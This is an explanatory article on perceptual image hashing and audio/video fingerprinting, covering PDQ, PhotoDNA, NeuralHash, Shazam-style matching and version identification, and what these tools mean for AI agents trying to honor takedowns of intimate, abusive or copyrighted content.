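# Perceptual hashing and content matching as tools for AI agents that honor removals

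## Removals, AI agents and fingerprints: the background

Perceptual hashing recognizes a picture, video or sound recording by how it looks or sounds rather than by the exact data in its file. A program computes a short code from each item. Similar items get similar codes, so the program can compare the codes instead of the items themselves. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, dates one of the oldest such systems, PhotoDNA, to 2009. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed it to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms have since used the same technique to find terrorist videos and intimate pictures shared without the depicted person's consent.

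Nearly all of this checking happens on platforms, usually when a user uploads something. An AI agent here means software that uses an AI model to find, open, summarize, store or repost material for a user. Unlike a platform, an agent moves between sites, so it may find on one site what another has taken down.

Suppose a woman finds a photograph of herself at a summer festival on site A and asks the site to take it down. Site A deletes it. A week later an agent is gathering pictures of the festival for a user's slide show, and it comes across these:

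- on site B, the same file under another name;
- on site C, a copy that a messaging app has recompressed, which looks the same and takes up less space;
- on site D, a crop of her head and shoulders inside a news article;
- on site E, a screenshot of the photograph with a caption typed across the bottom;
- on site F, another frame from the same shoot, a second or so later.

Nothing on sites B to F indicates what happened on site A. A person who had seen the original and knew of the request would pause at all five sites, but the agent has seen neither the original nor the request.

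### Who orders removals, and on what grounds

A *removal* is a decision by a platform, court, rightsholder, author or depicted person that a work should no longer be available in some place. After that decision, the work is a *restricted work*, like the photograph in the story above. The story leaves out the woman's reason for objecting, which matters a good deal.

Copyright may not help her, because the photographer usually owns it. In the United States, a photographer who objects sends a written notice to the service that hosts the picture. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the notice must identify the work and give enough information for the service to locate the infringing material.

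If the photograph is intimate, the person depicted has a claim of their own. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives a platform 48 hours after a valid request to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". The law covers both real pictures and realistic AI-made ones. Such material is usually called NCII, short for non-consensual intimate imagery. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a similar 48-hour duty.

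Removing CSAM requires no request, because the material itself is illegal. Specialist bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain keep lists of known items. Criminal law also covers terrorist content in many places, but Ofcom points out that there is no single, globally recognized definition of terrorism, so a video may be illegal in one country and legal in another. In the European Union, a national authority can order a host to remove terrorist content within an hour.

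Courts order removals in disputes over privacy or defamation, and these orders usually bind the parties to the case. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, subject to exceptions that include freedom of expression. This would be the woman's most likely route in Europe if the photograph is ordinary. Finally, an author may withdraw a work without any legal ground. If a photographer empties an online gallery, nobody else has a duty to do the same.

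### Why a removal stays where it was made

Deletion on site A does not affect site C, partly because a removal request goes to one recipient and covers one item. In the United States, a request to remove an intimate image goes to the platform that published it and must enable that platform to find the image. A copyright notice works the same way. The woman has to discover site C herself and send it another request.

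Victims of intimate image abuse say that trying to get their images removed is exhausting. SWGfL, the British charity behind the hash list StopNCII, works with these victims. Its *Government Includes NCII Register in the Crime and Policing Bill Amendments* describes survivors who report the same content again and again as it reappears, sometimes for years. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victim-survivors for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* and found that platforms' reporting processes were hostile, opaque and ineffective. The interviews show how much work falls on the person pictured, but 13 are too few to show how common that experience is.

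In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2026), a Home Office minister, describes the British 48-hour requirement as applying to platforms and search services, which must "remove (or de-index)" the image. De-indexing takes a page out of search results but leaves it online at the same address, so an agent that follows a link from another page will still find it.

A web server can answer a request with code 410 for a page that is gone, or 451 for one that the operator withholds for legal reasons, though many sites send 404, "not found", as they would for a mistyped address. An agent sees these codes only if it requests the old address on site A, and an agent looking at site C has no reason to do that. Even if it did, the code would not identify the missing picture. Deleting the picture from site A also does not change a copy already on site C.

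Shared lists of fingerprints come closest to a mark that follows an image from one platform to another. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the American law, encourages platforms in its guidance for businesses to send the hashes of removed pictures to StopNCII, or to NCMEC's Take It Down service if the images involve minors, so that other platforms can block the same pictures. The British government wants to go further. In February 2026 the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said that no woman should have to "chase platform after platform", and the UK government's *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours* sets out the aim that victims should have to report an image only once. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, the resulting Act requires ministers to designate a registry that informs internet services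 about such images. After an evaluation, ministers may also require services to share hashes with the registry.

These arrangements cover only some of the grounds for removal. In 2022 Ofcom found shared databases for CSAM, terrorist content and intimate images, but none for other harmful material. An ordinary festival portrait whose subject no longer wants it online would not belong in any of them. The arrangements are also for services that host or index content, and an agent that only reads a page does neither. The British government has said it is bringing chatbots within the scope of the Online Safety Act, which might narrow that gap, but a chatbot that answers questions raises different problems from an agent that collects and reposts pictures.

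### The terms of matching

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file's exact bytes, and it changes completely if even one byte changes. The file on site B has the same hash as the original because renaming a file doesn't change its contents. The copy on site C has a completely different hash because recompression changed its bytes.

A *perceptual hash* is a short code that a program computes from how an item appears. For instance, the program might shrink a picture to a small grey grid and record which squares are brighter than average. The copy on site C should have nearly the same perceptual hash as the original. *Fingerprint* is a broader term for any compact code used to recognize content, including the audio signatures that a phone app uses to identify a song.

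*Distance* is a number that says how far apart two fingerprints are. For codes made of ones and zeros it is often a count of the positions at which they differ. Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, reproduces an example made with PDQ, a hash function from Meta whose codes are 256 bits long:

| Change to the picture | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|
| Compressed to 20% of the file size | 2 |
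| Made 75% smaller | 10 |
| Noise added to 40% of the pixels | 14 |
| Cropped by 10 pixels | 18 |
| A different picture altogether | 120 |

Two unrelated codes of this length would differ at about 128 positions by chance, so a difference of 120 is roughly what two unrelated pictures would produce. The example uses a single picture, so it provides little evidence about reliability in general. Its crop is also only 10 pixels, and a news editor who keeps only the head and shoulders, as on site D, cuts away far more.

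The *threshold* is the largest distance that a system still counts as a match. With an illustrative threshold of 12, a system would match the compressed and shrunken versions in the table but not the noisy and cropped ones. With a threshold of 20, it would match all four.

A *hash list* is a database of fingerprints of known items, against which a system compares new ones. StopNCII is an example: a person computes the fingerprint of an intimate picture on their own device and submits only that, so the picture never leaves their hands. Ofcom's paper gives the matching rule in symbols. Write H for the hash function, d for the distance, ε for the threshold and D for the list. A new item s then matches if the list holds at least one entry h′ for which

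d(H(s), h′) ≤ ε.

Some list entries have been checked more closely than others. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) defines a *verified hash* as one whose source item had been judged to be intimate image abuse by the time the hash was added to the database. A fingerprint that a list accepts on the woman's word alone is unverified.

Perceptual hashing is inherently prone to two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a match between two items that are not the same content. Ofcom gives the example of two very similar pictures of different hamburgers, which may well match. A *false negative* is a copy of a listed item that the system fails to match. The screenshot on site E might be one if the caption alters enough of the picture. Ofcom knows of no perceptual hash function that is free of both errors. Raising the threshold catches more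 copies but also produces more false positives, and lowering it does the reverse.

A matching system's *precision* is the share of its declared matches that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of true copies that it finds. For example, an agent might check 1,000 pictures, 50 of which are copies of restricted works, and declare 40 matches, of which 36 are correct. Its precision is 36 out of 40, or 90%, and its recall is 36 out of 50, or 72%. Ofcom's amendments, which deal with intimate images, leave each platform to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". The platform must weigh the risk of harm on its service, the proportion of false positives and its ability to catch them, and must review the balance at least every six months.

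### Matching known items and classifying new ones

Everything so far concerns items that somebody has already identified. In *classification*, a model instead estimates what kind of picture it is examining, for instance whether it shows nudity or violence, and the picture may be on no list. *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper about software for analyzing reports of internet crimes against children, describes hash systems as highly effective at finding known material at scale but unable to detect anything that nobody has hashed. Regulators treat the two as separate tools. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), completed with its final decisions on 16 November 2026, recommends that certain services use hash matching for CSAM and separately recommends that they use technology capable of detecting previously unidentified CSAM. At that date, the measures still had to pass through Parliament.

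A classifier has some chance of detecting CSAM because what makes the material illegal is largely visible in it. Most other removals depend on facts that the content doesn't show, such as whether the subject of a festival photograph has asked for its deletion, whether the person in an intimate picture consented, or whether a song is licensed. A classifier can still flag a picture as sensitive, but an agent trying to honor removals needs some record of the decision, such as a list entry, to connect the picture to a removal.

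Matching can also miss a new picture of the same person, such as the second frame on site F. Its fingerprint may be close to the original's or far from it, depending on how much the woman moved between frames. Perceptual hashing measures the similarity of whole images and does not recognize the people or objects in them, so a match on site F would be partly luck.

### Three questions that a match can blur together

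When an agent comes across one of the five versions, it has at least three questions to answer. A fingerprint bears directly on only one of them, so a match alone doesn't settle the matter.

Fingerprints help determine whether two items are the same content, with the errors described above. Matching is trivial for site B and easy for site C. For sites D and E, the result depends on the method and the threshold.

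Whether a removal covers an item depends on who ordered the removal, on what ground and in what words. The crop on site D may plainly come from the same photograph and still be lawful, if the article reports on a matter of public interest. The frame on site F is a different photograph, but the woman may have asked site A to delete every picture from that afternoon. These cases lack an *identity standard*, a rule for how alike two items must be to count as the same work for the purpose of a removal. A threshold is a software setting and may not match that standard.

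An agent that finds a match could leave the picture out of the slide show, use the article's text without the image, tell the user what it found, or carry on. The right choice may depend on whether the agent is reading a page or reposting its contents. Ofcom's rules for platforms already treat the question of what to do separately from matching. The first time a picture matches an unverified hash, the platform must treat the match as a reason for suspicion and review the picture. In other cases it may take the picture down at once if it has enough confidence in its system. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a survey of techniques for establishing where media come from, also recommends manual review of potential matches, and notes that this can significantly increase storage costs. A large platform can employ reviewers. An agent on an errand will often have only its user to ask,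 and showing the user the picture may be what the woman wanted to prevent.

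## How image fingerprints decide that two pictures match

A perceptual hash discards most of the detail in a picture and keeps a rough description that recompression barely changes. This lets it match the festival photograph to the recompressed copy on site C.

Hash functions differ in what they keep, but most follow the same steps, which *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) describes. A program first normalizes the picture to a fixed size and a fixed range of pixel values, often in grey. It then extracts features, such as average brightness or the change in brightness from one point to the next, and turns them into a string of ones and zeros. Finally, it measures the distance between strings and applies the threshold.

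Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023), in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*, write everything before the comparison as a single function:

H : ℝ^(h×w×c) → {0,1}^k

An image fingerprint function takes a grid of pixels, each with one or more color values, and outputs a code that has the same number of bits for every picture. A 12-megapixel color photograph consists of 36 million numbers, and some functions reduce it to fewer than a hundred bits, so a great many pictures must share each code. The designer must ensure that pictures with the same or nearly the same code are ones people would call the same.

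### PDQ from pixels to code

Facebook, now Meta, released PDQ as open-source software in August 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an older open function, pHash, as an inspiration but describes PDQ as a distinct algorithm built from scratch. Twenning and colleagues, who summarize Meta's technical paper on how PDQ works, consider the two very similar.

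The program first converts the picture to luminance, which is brightness without color, and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. According to pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for an independent version of PDQ, a large picture is first reduced to at most 512 pixels a side, then smoothed on the way to 64. Every original pixel contributes to the result, so in a 12-megapixel photograph each of the 4,096 grey values represents nearly 3,000 pixels, and a speck of dust or a little noise hardly changes any of them.

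The small picture still records brightness place by place. PDQ next applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes the same picture as a sum of wave patterns, like overlapping ripples of light and dark, and calculates the strength of each one. Call the small picture A. Apart from a constant factor, the strength of the pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is

B(u,v) = Σₓ Σᵧ A(x,y) · cos[π(2x+1)u/128] · cos[π(2y+1)v/128],

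where x and y run from 0 to 63. Low values of u and v belong to broad patterns, such as a bright sky above a dark crowd. High values belong to fine texture, such as strands of hair. PDQ keeps a block of 16 by 16 strengths for the broad patterns and discards the other fifteen-sixteenths.

This is the main reason the copy on site C should match. JPEG compression saves space largely by coarsening fine detail, which PDQ ignores anyway. *MONET* (2026) describes a large collection of captioned pictures whose developers used pHash to find duplicates. The paper explains that pHash also discards fine detail, so it tolerates mild recompression, resizing and small overlays.

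In the last step, the program finds the median of the 256 strengths and produces the 256-bit code by writing a 1 for every strength above the median and a 0 for the rest. The code doesn't record how far each strength lies from the median, so some edits leave it unchanged. For example, if no pixel is already close to pure white, brightening every pixel by 10% makes every strength and the median grow by 10%, and no bit changes.

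PDQ also produces a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how much the brightness varies across the small picture. A photograph of an overcast sky has almost no pattern, so the bits in its hash depend on faint noise. Meta's documentation, quoted on pkg.go.dev, says users should discard any hash that scores 49 or below. An agent would therefore have no PDQ fingerprint worth comparing for a picture that scores this low.

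The crop on site D is difficult for a different reason. An editor cut the photograph down to the woman's head and shoulders, and the program stretches what remains across the whole 64-by-64 square. This changes the position and size of her face, and with them the strengths of most of the wave patterns. The documentation for another independent version, docs.rs' *pdqhash 0.1.1*, lists light crops among the changes that leave similar hashes, but notes that PDQ works better when a picture keeps its overall structure than when its pixels move. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test of the software by researchers at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, states that PDQ is not built for cropping at all.

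PDQ can account for mirror images and quarter turns. Mirroring a picture from left to right only reverses the sign of every other column of strengths, so the program can compute the codes for all eight orientations from one transform. But Dalins and colleagues warn that checking all eight against a list slows each search and gives unrelated pictures more chances to match.

Computing the code itself takes little time. In 2019, Dalins and colleagues found that PDQ took about 0.08 seconds for most pictures on a laptop, while an ordinary cryptographic hash took 0.02 seconds or less. An agent collecting fifty pictures for a slide show could fingerprint them all in a few seconds.

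### Counting the differences

PDQ's measure of distance, the number of differing bits, is called the *Hamming distance*. For codes a and b it is

d(a,b) = Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

Here are two invented codes of 16 bits, one for the festival photograph and one for a recompressed copy:

| Picture | Bits 1–4 | Bits 5–8 | Bits 9–12 | Bits 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1011 | 0010 | 1110 | 0100 |
| Copy | 1011 | 0110 | 1100 | 0100 |

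The codes differ at position 6, where the original has a 0 and the copy has a 1, and at position 11, where it is the other way round. The Hamming distance is 2, so the pictures match at any threshold of 2 or more.

Sixteen bits are far too few for real use. If each bit were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, two unrelated codes would differ at eight positions on average, but about one pair in 480 would be within a distance of 2. An agent that checked one picture against a list of a few thousand such codes would expect several accidental matches.

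Two unrelated 256-bit PDQ codes differ in about 128 bits by chance. According to Dalins and colleagues, PDQ's developers reported that a distance of 30 bits or less was a good measure for confident matches. Documentation quoted on pkg.go.dev sets the limit at 31, which means that at least 225 of the 256 bits, or about 88%, must agree. All four altered copies in the example that Cole reproduces fall within this limit, including the one with 10 pixels cropped off.

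The difference between 30 and 31 rarely matters. PDQ splits the strengths at their median, so half the bits in an ordinary code are ones. If one bit falls from 1 to 0, another must rise from 0 to 1 to keep the balance, as in the invented example, so distances are even. Dalins and colleagues observed this in their tests. Odd distances turned up mainly for very small thumbnails, which contain too little detail for an even split.

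Some tools report the percentage of matching bits instead of the distance, and that percentage is easy to misread. Unrelated pictures match on about half their bits by chance, so "50% similar" means no resemblance.

If each bit were an independent coin toss, the chance that two unrelated 256-bit codes differ in 31 or fewer bits would be roughly one in 10³⁷. Even a threshold of 80 would produce an accidental match for only about one pair in a billion. The developers still recommend a limit as strict as 31, presumably in part because the codes of real pictures are not random. Thousands of holiday photographs, for example, have a bright sky above a dark foreground, so their codes are more alike than chance would make them.

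*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), which proposes a hash for tracing AI-made pictures, describes the same test in reverse, counting the bits that agree and declaring a match when the count exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the probability that a picture that is not a copy will exceed that threshold. A developer can calculate this probability by treating each bit as a coin toss or measure it on real pictures, and the two results can differ greatly.

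### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Microsoft has described PhotoDNA only in outline. It says the program converts a picture to greyscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each square. Those numbers make up the hash. Current researchers, including Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, give its length as 1,152 bits.

PhotoDNA also compares hashes by distance, but Microsoft has not disclosed which distance it uses or where it sets the threshold. Outside researchers have had to choose their own. They treat each hash as a list of numbers and measure how far the numbers lie apart, usually in one of two ways:

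L1(x,y) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|  and  L2(x,y) = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²).

If one list began 12, 200, 31 and another began 14, 197, 31, these three entries would add 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 to the L1 distance. For L2, they would add 4 + 9 + 0 = 13 to the sum under the square root. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite earlier studies that recommended an L2 threshold between 150 and 175, or an L1 threshold of 1,800. Those values come from experiments with leaked code, so Microsoft may not count every match in a published study as a match.

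Access to PhotoDNA is also limited. Microsoft provides it free to qualified organizations that combat child exploitation, and Dalins and colleagues noted in 2019 that users had to sign a license before they received the code. A developer who wants an agent to recognize restricted festival portraits probably wouldn't qualify. Anyone can run PDQ for free, but its hashes can't be compared with PhotoDNA hashes, so an agent that has only PDQ can't check images against a list that holds only PhotoDNA hashes.

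Apple announced NeuralHash in August 2021 as part of a plan, since withdrawn, to check photographs on customers' devices for known CSAM. Twenning and colleagues pieced together its steps from Apple's limited documentation and others' reverse engineering. The program resizes a picture to 360 by 360 pixels, keeps the color and scales each value to between −1 and 1. A neural network then turns the picture into a list of numbers called descriptors. Apple trained the network, on data it has not identified, to give similar-looking pictures lists that point in nearly the same direction.

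A technique called *locality-sensitive hashing* compresses the descriptors into 96 bits. In its common form, each bit belongs to a fixed plane through the space of possible descriptors and records which side of the plane the picture falls on. If the planes are random, the chance that one of them separates two lists at an angle θ is θ/180°, so the expected distance between their codes is

96 × θ/180°.

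Lists 7.5 degrees apart would differ at about four bits, and lists at right angles at about 48, which is what chance would produce.

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) sets a stricter goal than a small distance between hashes. A picture that someone has slightly cropped, resized or converted to black and white should get exactly the same hash as the original, so that a system could find it by looking for an identical hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as also allowing for hashes that are merely close. Apple's plan included a threshold of 30, but that was the number of matching pictures an account needed before Apple could examine any of them, not a distance between two hashes like PDQ's 30.

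Apple never published the network's training data, but *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* describes a similar hash made from public parts. It starts with DINOv2, a network trained to give stable results when a picture is cropped, blurred or recolored. DINOv2 produces 768 numbers for each picture. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces these to 96, and locality-sensitive hashing turns them into 96 bits.

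An engineer can read PDQ's published steps and predict which changes to a picture will leave its code unchanged. A neural hash has no equivalent steps to read because its tolerance for change comes from training. If it was trained to treat a picture and its crop as the same, it may match site D's head-and-shoulders crop to the original where PDQ would not. It may also match pictures that nobody intended it to match, and engineers can only find those matches by testing.

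### Why code length is a compromise

Each extra bit in a code doubles the number of possible codes and leaves more room between unrelated pictures. The version of pHash in *MONET* uses 64 bits. It shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and keeps an 8-by-8 block of wave strengths, a quarter as many as PDQ keeps. At distances of up to 4, the matches included copies that differed only in compression, resolution or color grading. As the allowed distance grew, pHash began to group unrelated pictures with similar layouts. Some unrelated pictures even had almost identical codes, because 64 bits describe little beyond the broad arrangement of light and dark.

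A collection of N pictures contains about N²/2 pairs, so if a match requires identical codes, accidental matches become likely once N approaches the square root of the number of possible codes. With 96-bit codes, that point comes at about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion, pictures.

The estimate holds only if every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the bits are independent of one another. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested both conditions for NeuralHash, using 30,000 pictures without people and 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The pictures without people came close to meeting the conditions, but the faces did not. For the faces, 30 of the 96 bits took the same value more than 65% of the time, and about 14% of the pairs of bits agreed clearly more or less often than chance would predict. Correcting only for the uneven bits reduces the estimate from 280 trillion pictures to about 12 trillion.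 When the researchers hashed about 200,000 faces, they found the first two different faces with the same code after only about 70,000.

PDQ's bits show some of the same unevenness. Dalins and colleagues found more bias within a single collection of police case images than across several collections combined. They had expected this because pictures of one kind share features. Passport photographs, for example, all show a head and shoulders against a plain background. Extra bits help separate two portraits only if they record a difference between them. Festival portraits also tend to have similar hashes, so an agent searching through them should expect 96 or 256 bits to give less protection than calculated.

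The drawback of a longer code is that it can carry more information about the picture. PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits amount to 144 bytes, enough to store a 12-by-12-pixel grey thumbnail. PDQ's 256 bits fill 32 bytes, and NeuralHash's 96 bits fill 12 bytes.

How much the code reveals about a picture matters most when the picture is intimate and its subject has agreed to share only the code. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) examined the web page of NCMEC's Take It Down and found that the service uses PDQ. As with StopNCII, only the code leaves the reporter's device, so the reporter depends on it revealing little.

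Microsoft states that nobody can use a PhotoDNA hash to recreate a picture. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes a blog post that disputed this claim on the grounds that the hashes might contain enough information to synthesize images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite later work in which neural networks partly reconstructed pictures from PhotoDNA hashes.

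Shorter codes can also leak information about a picture. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* also reviews two studies in which researchers used NeuralHash's 96 bits to guess what kind of object a picture showed. In one, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, the guesses were right at most 52% of the time, and only for some categories. That reveals much less than a reconstructed picture would, but more than a random string of bits would. A code's length limits how much it can reveal, but the actual amount depends on which features the designers chose to keep.

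### What the code leaves out

All these functions use only the pixels. A camera may write the photographer's name into the file, and an agency may attach a license, but neither affects the code. The photographer's own copy, one that a magazine paid for and a stolen one therefore all get the same code if they look the same.

The second frame on site F showed that the code doesn't identify the person in the picture, and Microsoft says PhotoDNA is not facial recognition. An agent with a fingerprint of the woman's photograph might even flag a picture of a stranger who stood in the same spot in the same light.

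The words around a picture don't affect its fingerprint either. On site D, the photograph illustrates a news article. If a harasser posted the same crop above the pictured woman's home address, the fingerprint would be identical. The caption on site E is inside the image, so it affects the fingerprint, but only as a band of light and dark shapes. Captions reading "posted with her permission" and "posted against her wishes" could produce almost the same fingerprint.

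A fingerprint also doesn't contain the reason somebody put it on a list. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, points out that Apple's planned system for finding CSAM would have worked just as well with any other pictures in the database. For example, the blog says, Apple could have added Beeple's digital artwork *Everydays* to the list and found everyone who had a copy. Apple (2021) likewise explained that it had not trained NeuralHash on CSAM, and that the algorithm was designed to determine whether one image is really the same as another.

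A record stored alongside the code could supply some of these facts. Cole describes such a plan at Hypha, which works with the Starling Lab to establish where media come from. Their database already links information about each picture to the cryptographic hash of the original file, but any alteration breaks that link. They would like to add perceptual hashes so that someone who finds an altered copy can still reach the record. A false match, however, would attach one photographer's name to another's picture.

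## How audio and video matching recognizes a recording

A copy of a song or video may begin anywhere in the original and last only a few seconds. Most audio and video matching systems therefore compute many small codes along the length of a recording and check whether the copy's codes occur in the same order and at the same pace as the original's.

Suppose the user who wanted festival pictures now wants music and video clips too. One of the bands has persuaded site A to take down the studio recording of its best-known song. The agent finds three phone videos on other sites: one where the studio recording plays over the loudspeakers between acts, one where the band performs the song on stage, and one where a fan sings it at home with a guitar. A person who knew the song would recognize it in all three, but a standard audio fingerprint would normally match only the loudspeaker video.

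### Peaks, pairs and votes

*An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (Wang, 2003) explains the method behind Shazam, a service that names a song from up to 15 seconds of sound captured by a phone. According to TechSpot's *how shazam works*, Shazam has probably changed its algorithm since Apple acquired it in 2018, but the core principles of audio identification remain the same.

The program starts from a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment. It keeps only the peaks, points with more energy than everything near them, and records their times and frequencies but not their loudness. Crowd noise adds some peaks and hides others, but the strongest peaks in the music tend to survive. Turning up the bass usually leaves a peak at the same time and frequency.

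A single peak is weak evidence because many recordings have energy at, say, 440 hertz. The program therefore pairs each peak with several that follow it and makes a code from the two frequencies and the time between them. If each of these three numbers takes 10 bits, the 30-bit code is about a million times more specific than one frequency alone. Both peaks in a pair must survive for the code to match, so if half the peaks survive, only a quarter of the pairs do. But when each peak has ten partners, a surviving peak almost always has at least one surviving partner.

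The program looks up each code from the clip in its database. Whenever a track contains the same code, the program calculates

offset = time in the track − time in the clip.

If the clip comes from that track, the true matches all have the same offset, while accidental matches have scattered ones. Here are five invented pairs from the loudspeaker video:

| Pair | Frequencies (Hz) | Gap between peaks (s) | Time in clip (s) | Time in track (s) | Offset (s) |
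|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440, 660 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 880, 520 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| 3 | 330, 990 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 17.5 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 610, 740 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 66.5 | 62.0 |
| 5 | 440, 520 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |

Four pairs give an offset of 62.0 seconds, so the clip probably begins 62 seconds into the track. Pair 3 also occurs in the track, but at an unrelated moment. The score is the number of pairs that share the most common offset, in this case 4.

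A high score means a close match, so the threshold here is the lowest score that counts as a match. To set it, Wang collected the scores of tracks that did not match and estimated the highest score a wrong track would get in a database of a given size. An engineer can then choose an acceptable false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%, and find the threshold that achieves it.

A real clip produces far more than five pairs, and the program can still recognize it after most of them are lost. Wang found that a badly corrupted 15-second clip could still give a significant match when only 1% to 2% of its codes survived. In a test with pub noise and a database of 10,000 popular tracks, the program recognized half of the 15-second clips even when the noise was about eight times as powerful as the music. It recognized half of the 5-second clips when the noise was about twice as powerful. It could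 also identify several tracks playing at once.

### Short codes in a row

*A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System* (Haitsma and Kalker, 2002) describes another influential method. It cuts the sound into overlapping 0.37-second frames, with a new frame starting every 11.6 milliseconds, and computes a 32-bit code for each frame instead of looking for peaks.

For each frame, the program measures the energy in 33 frequency bands between 300 and 2,000 hertz. Write E(n,m) for the energy of frame n in band m. Bit m of the frame's code is 1 if

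[E(n,m) − E(n,m+1)] − [E(n−1,m) − E(n−1,m+1)] > 0,

and 0 otherwise. In words, the bit records whether the difference between two neighboring bands has grown since the previous frame. Haitsma and Kalker found in experiments that the sign of this change survives many kinds of processing.

One code is too short to identify a song, so the program compares blocks of 256 codes, which cover about three seconds and contain 8,192 bits. It compares two blocks by Hamming distance, as with PDQ, and they match if fewer than 35% of their bits (at most 2,867) differ.

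That limit is much looser than PDQ's 31 bits out of 256, about 12%. It can be looser because each block has 8,192 bits, which keeps unrelated recordings very close to the 50% difference expected by chance. The bits are not independent, because overlapping frames share most of their sound. In 100,000 random pairs of blocks, the differences spread about three times as widely around 50% as they would if the bits were independent. Allowing for this wider spread, Haitsma and Kalker calculated a false positive rate of about 4 in 10²⁰ for each comparison. They extrapolated this rate from a fitted curve, because 100,000 pairs are far too few to observe so rare an event.

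The test of the method's tolerance used only four excerpts, including music by Carl Orff and AC/DC. Ordinary MP3 compression changed about 8% of the bits, and a simulated mobile call with poor reception changed 25% to 32%. Changing the tempo by 4% without changing the pitch altered about 20%. Changing both by 4%, as happens when a record player runs fast or slow, altered 36% to 47%, too many for any of those copies to match.

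Searching by distance is slow if the program must try every position. A database of 10,000 five-minute songs holds about 250 million codes, and comparing a block with each position would have taken 20 minutes on a computer of the time. The program instead assumes that at least one of the clip's 256 codes has survived without errors. It looks up exact matches for those codes in the database and compares whole blocks only at those positions, which took about 1.5 milliseconds. For badly degraded sound, it also tries changing the bits most likely to be wrong.

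Haitsma and Kalker also explain why a fingerprint system needs to measure the distance between fingerprints, rather than give a slightly altered copy exactly the same hash as the original, as Apple hoped to do with pictures. Perceptual similarity is not transitive. A remastered song may sound the same as the CD, and a poor copy of the remaster may sound the same as the remaster, yet a listener could easily tell the poor copy from the CD. If recordings that sound the same always had the same fingerprint, all three would need to share one. An agent that compared each new copy with the last one it had accepted could drift a long way from the restricted work in small steps.

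### The recording and the song

A recording captures one performance of a song, or composition, which is the melody, harmony and words that many performers can use. Wang wrote that Shazam's method was "not expected to generalize to live recordings". In the case of the five pairs, if the band plays a little faster on stage and holds some notes longer, the gaps between peaks change, and so do most of the codes. The offsets of any codes that still match will drift as the performance runs ahead of the studio version.

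The method is so sensitive to timing that Wang suspected some artists of lip-syncing when their concerts matched their studio recordings. It could also pick out the right performance from several by the same artist that a listener could hardly tell apart. This helps when a removal applies only to the studio recording, because the agent would not mistake the fan's cover for it. If the removal applies to the song itself, the fingerprint misses both the cover and the concert.

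Researchers call the search for other performances of a song *version identification*. *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions* (Araz, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) tested programs built for this task and programs built to find exact tracks on the same database of about 116,000 tracks. In the exact-track test, each program had to find the source of a 10-second clip. In the version test, it received a whole track and ranked the other tracks. The version score is close to 1 if the program puts the song's other versions at the top and close to 0 if it scatters them among unrelated tracks.

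| Program | Built to recognize | Exact track ranked first, clean clip | Exact track ranked first, altered clip | Version score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMFP | Recordings | 97.4% | 48.8% | 0.01 |
| Fish | Versions | 83.7% | 74.4% | 0.69 |
| CLAP | Sounds in general | 84.5% | 32.1% | 0.02 |

NMFP, a neural audio fingerprint, found nearly every recording but almost no other versions of them. Araz and colleagues trained another model, Fish, on pairs of 20-second segments in which different performers play the same musical phrase. Fish was less exact than NMFP on clean clips but did better on altered ones. The alterations were severe, including pitch shifts of up to an octave and speeds from half to double the original.

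Programs can also match live recordings to studio versions. In *Automatic Live Music Song Identification Using Multi-level Deep Sequence Similarity Learning* (2025), the best system found the correct studio version for 87.1% of live recordings in a collection the researchers gathered by hand. Amateur uploads are harder to match because of talking, crowd noise and poor microphones. In *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild*, Hachmeier, Araz and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 1.1 million versions, over half of them unofficial YouTube uploads, and used them to retrain an existing version-matching program. The program improved more on the noisy uploads than on official releases.

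Hachmeier and colleagues needed both kinds of matching. They wanted new performances, so they used an open fingerprinting tool to discard repeat uploads of the same recording, which removed 31% of the candidates. They then checked 320 of the remaining pairs by hand. About 96% were versions of the right song, but nearly 7% of those were near duplicates that the tool had missed.

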